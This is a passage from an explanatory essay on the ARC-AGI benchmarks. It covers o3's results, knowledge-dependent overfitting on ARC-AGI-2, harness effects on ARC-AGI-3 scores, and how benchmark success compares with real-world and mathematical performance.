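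OpenAI announced its o3 results that December. ARC Prize estimates, using later prices, that the lower-compute setting cost $26 per puzzle and the higher-compute setting $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. After o3, ARC Prize began requiring developers to report costs with their scores.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75 per cent of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. Stored answers are unlikely to explain the result, since the test puzzles were different and 300 is very few compared with Cole's millions. The quality of the test was a more serious problem. In the 2020 competition, entries that all used some form of brute-force search had between them solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 carried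 little information about general intelligence, though o3 solved well more than that fraction.

### Chollet's revised position

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, but gives little indication of how much. He had changed his view of what existing AI systems could do, but not his view of models that had only been scaled up. In a 2025 talk, summarized in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, had scored only about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. He credited the progress to *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches, reasons or updates itself while working on a new task.

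Comparisons within a single model support Chollet. GPT-4o's score rose from 5 to 43 per cent with Greenblatt's method and no further pretraining, so pretraining alone had not been enough to reach the higher score.

Pretraining may have supplied more than skill. Searching for a program is hard because the number of possible programs grows enormously with their length, and Chollet had told Patel that a search would need a deep learning model to guide it. In his explanation of o3, which was partly speculation because OpenAI had not published the details, the underlying language model guides the search. Greenblatt's method also depended on a language model. If pretraining makes it possible to find a new program in thousands of attempts instead of trillions, it contributes to the ability to adapt.

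Test-time adaptation also improves with more computing per puzzle. Greenblatt gained about 3 percentage points each time he doubled the number of programs. For o3, 172 times as much computing added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling. Chollet wrote that nobody could have matched o3 by applying more computing to GPT-4. Greenblatt's estimate that his method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70 per cent supports this. OpenAI's methods used computing much more efficiently, so o3 was more than a larger version of earlier systems.

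Chollet was therefore right about what language models lacked, but the optimists Patel quoted judged better how hard it would be to add. Chollet had doubted that a language model would score 80 per cent on ARC within a year, and o3 did so in about six months, although it had been trained on public ARC puzzles.

To measure what pretraining contributes, researchers would need to apply the same adaptation method to smaller and larger pretrained models that had not been trained on ARC puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released does not provide this comparison. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained that version directly on ARC, but it had also made other changes and allowed less compute per task.

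## What it shows when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. After o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, ARC Prize released two harder versions, and by December 2026 AI systems had largely mastered those as well. Such a result could mean that developers raised the score by using priors or training data aimed at the test. It could also mean that the systems gained a real ability to learn new tasks, but only certain kinds. Or they could have become generally intelligent, able to learn whatever people can, about as efficiently as people do.

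A high score is compatible with all three, and part of a score can come from developers preparing the system for the benchmark while the rest reflects real ability. Telling them apart requires knowing how developers prepared the system and how well it performs on other kinds of task.

### ARC-AGI-2 and knowledge-dependent overfitting

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, uses the same kind of grid puzzle as ARC-AGI-1 but with more complex rules. Chollet meant it to test whether a system can combine familiar concepts in new ways. At first o3 scored only 1 or 2 per cent, according to The Decoder. The evidence that people can solve these puzzles is better than it was in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

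In ARC Prize's yearly competition, entries run offline on hidden puzzles. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03 per cent. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Because the puzzles were hidden, entrants could not store the answers, but they could train on similar puzzles. The 2025 winners, a team called NVARC, trained heavily on synthetic puzzles.

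Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that hidden puzzles had become a weaker safeguard against overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, and a hidden test exposes this. But a reasoning model can adapt its knowledge to puzzles somewhat different from those it trained on. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on plenty of public material can do well on them and still fail at anything less familiar. They called this *knowledge-dependent overfitting*.

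Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material. It does not show how much the material helped, since knowing the colours does not by itself solve a task. Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure the benefit or tell whether developers had intended it.

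Systems with less preparation give a rough idea of how much preparation matters. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for a rule with the help of hand-written detectors for core knowledge, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Hand-coded priors could therefore achieve a small part of the score at very low cost, but nowhere near 91 per cent.

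The leading entries also did a lot of work on each puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs for the hidden rule, and another step then inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The language model may well have been trained on public ARC puzzles, but it still had to find a rule for each new one.

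The ARC-AGI-2 results therefore suggest that preparation contributed to the scores, but that the systems could also solve new puzzles of a familiar kind. Chollet and colleagues had expected something like this, writing in January that reaching the competition's target accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency would need new science.

Whether they were right about efficiency depends on whether one measures computing or data. Frieder's system had twelve hours on four graphics processors, or about three minutes for each of the 240 puzzles, so it did not need an enormous amount of computing. But Vakde considers ARC still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes language models and systems trained on large amounts of synthetic data. Chollet's definition of intelligence gives great weight to efficiency with data.

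### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 moved further from anything developers had prepared for. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade turn-based games with thousands of levels. The player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. It has to try actions, see what they change, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. As in the earlier versions, the games are meant to require only core knowledge.

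The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline, so a system that finishes a level by long trial and error gets less credit. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a level's weight also rises in proportion to its number, so a system that completed only the first level of a six-level game could earn at most 1/21 of the total, or just under 5 per cent.

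ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and actions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. The two scores used different reasoning-effort settings,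 but at the setting that produced 62.7 per cent, the model still scored 98.6 per cent with the second harness.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. That is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 comparison of deep learning models to a lookup table.

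Developers could have trained models on similar games after the release in March, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. ARC Prize looks for signs of this by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, since a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private ones are leaking. But even a model trained on similar games would have to discover the rules and goal of each new one. The results are therefore evidence of a real ability to learn, at least in small, turn-based worlds.

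Counting actions brings ARC closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it measures how much experience of a game a system needs. But the count leaves out everything the model learned in training, so the dispute over how to count pretraining applies to it too.

### Whether a better harness buys skill

In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarizes older material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per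 cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

Later models showed gaps at least as large. The first row of this table gives OpenAI's results on the public games, and the others give ARC Prize's results, including those it announced in December as Faisal reports them:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
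| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result and says they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This makes comparisons fairer and also tests whether a model can select useful information to record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on this harness in December, at 81.2 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore close to saturated only when systems can preserve their reasoning, and scores on the standard harness still differ between models.

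OpenAI has the better case on the narrower question of whether its settings "bought" skill, in Chollet's sense. The settings let the model keep what it has already worked out. Neither gives it any information about the games, so in Chollet's terms they add no relevant priors. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for humans and AI systems, and human testers remember their plans from one move to the next.

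Developers can raise a model's skill at a benchmark by building knowledge of the test into its harness. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent with software that makes the model write, run and correct a program for each puzzle. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that one observer doubted the method would carry over to real applications. Poetiq replied that its ARC solver was specialized, but that the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Some of the credit for the higher score therefore belongs to the developers, who knew what form the puzzles would take.

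Better memory also does not make a model a better learner in general. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave two smaller models a series of ARC-AGI-1 tasks that recurred with new grids. The models could use a feedback budget to get worked examples, and they lost credit for wrong answers. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, kept notes in its harness, with expert guidance on storing a program for each task. On fresh versions of tasks it had met, it used 74 per cent less of its feedback budget than it did without notes. On new tasks it used 7 per cent less, a difference that could easily be chance. The other model used 29 per cent less on new tasks after its parameters were trained to imitate GLM.

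Those models kept notes from one task to the next, whereas OpenAI's settings preserve reasoning within a single game. Still, the experiment shows whether a system that has learned one game gets better at learning others, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

### Real work and open problems

If a high ARC score meant general intelligence, systems that earn one should also do well on tasks that look nothing like ARC. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested it and two other leading models on a wide range of robot-control tasks, such as assembling furniture. In 14 of the 22 sets of tests, at least half of the tests were too hard for all three models. Across the three models, the success rate was 38 per cent for moving objects and 11 per cent for using tools.

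*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is more positive. It finds that with a strong harness and enough attempts, Astra comes close to saturating many individual robot benchmarks, but transfer from one task to another remains difficult. Physical control requires abilities that a grid game does not, so these failures need not mean that Astra is bad at learning, but they do show that its ability is still far from covering the human range. Chollet's example of broad generalization, a robot making coffee, is also a physical task.

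Results on paid work are similar. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had almost perfectly mastered ARC-AGI-3, yet it fell short on roughly four fifths of the projects. Most people without professional training would fail at them too. The index measures skill, so a low score is only weak evidence of an inability to learn. But the sixteenfold rise in 13 months does show that AI progress extended well beyond puzzles and games.

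In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI compared six models on tasks from its own research work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its index of benchmark scores, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch AI used its own tasks and did its own grading, but the results support Chollet's warning that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in what they can do.

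Mathematics offers the best evidence against the idea that these gains came only from training data and developers' prior knowledge. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* (2026). Nobody had a proof to put in the training data, so the problem meets Chollet's requirement that the solution be new to both the system and its developers.

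The result also fits the account of AI's limits that Chollet and colleagues gave in January. They wrote that AI could reliably automate tasks if its training covered the relevant knowledge and something could check its answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, since models are trained on a vast amount of it and a computer can check a proof. The result is therefore evidence of a real but limited ability, though one that extends much further than ARC's critics of AI had reason to expect and now covers some of the hardest problems people have ever posed. In the same article, Chollet and colleagues described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction, a judgment that looked much less safe ten months later.

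### New versions and moving goalposts

ARC Prize does not regard any of its saturated benchmarks as proof of general intelligence, and it is already building the next one. Critics could complain that it moves the goalposts whenever AI succeeds. In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores would last only until models had better memory. Within about two months, a better model with better memory had scored 99.9 per cent.

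ARC Prize replies that each version measures the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet gave a matching criterion in December 2024, when he said that general intelligence will have arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, a saturated version shows that one gap has closed, and designers then look for another.

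The timing supports ARC Prize, which began work on new tests before machines had met the requirements of the old ones. Chollet was preparing ARC-AGI-3 while leading systems still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), work on the fourth version had begun and a fifth was planned by the time the third appeared in March 2026. The risk of leaks from the semi-private tasks is another reason to replace the tests about once a year.

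However, a new test can show that a gap remains but can't rule one out, because designers who fail to find one may not have looked hard enough. A critic who relies on this criterion can therefore always postpone the verdict. The fairest safeguard is for ARC Prize to say, before each version is beaten, what success on it would show.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, will test this. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require creating new ideas as well as applying known ones. Invention is hard for most people too, so to satisfy Chollet's criterion, the designers will have to find kinds of invention that are easy for ordinary people but hard for systems able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis.
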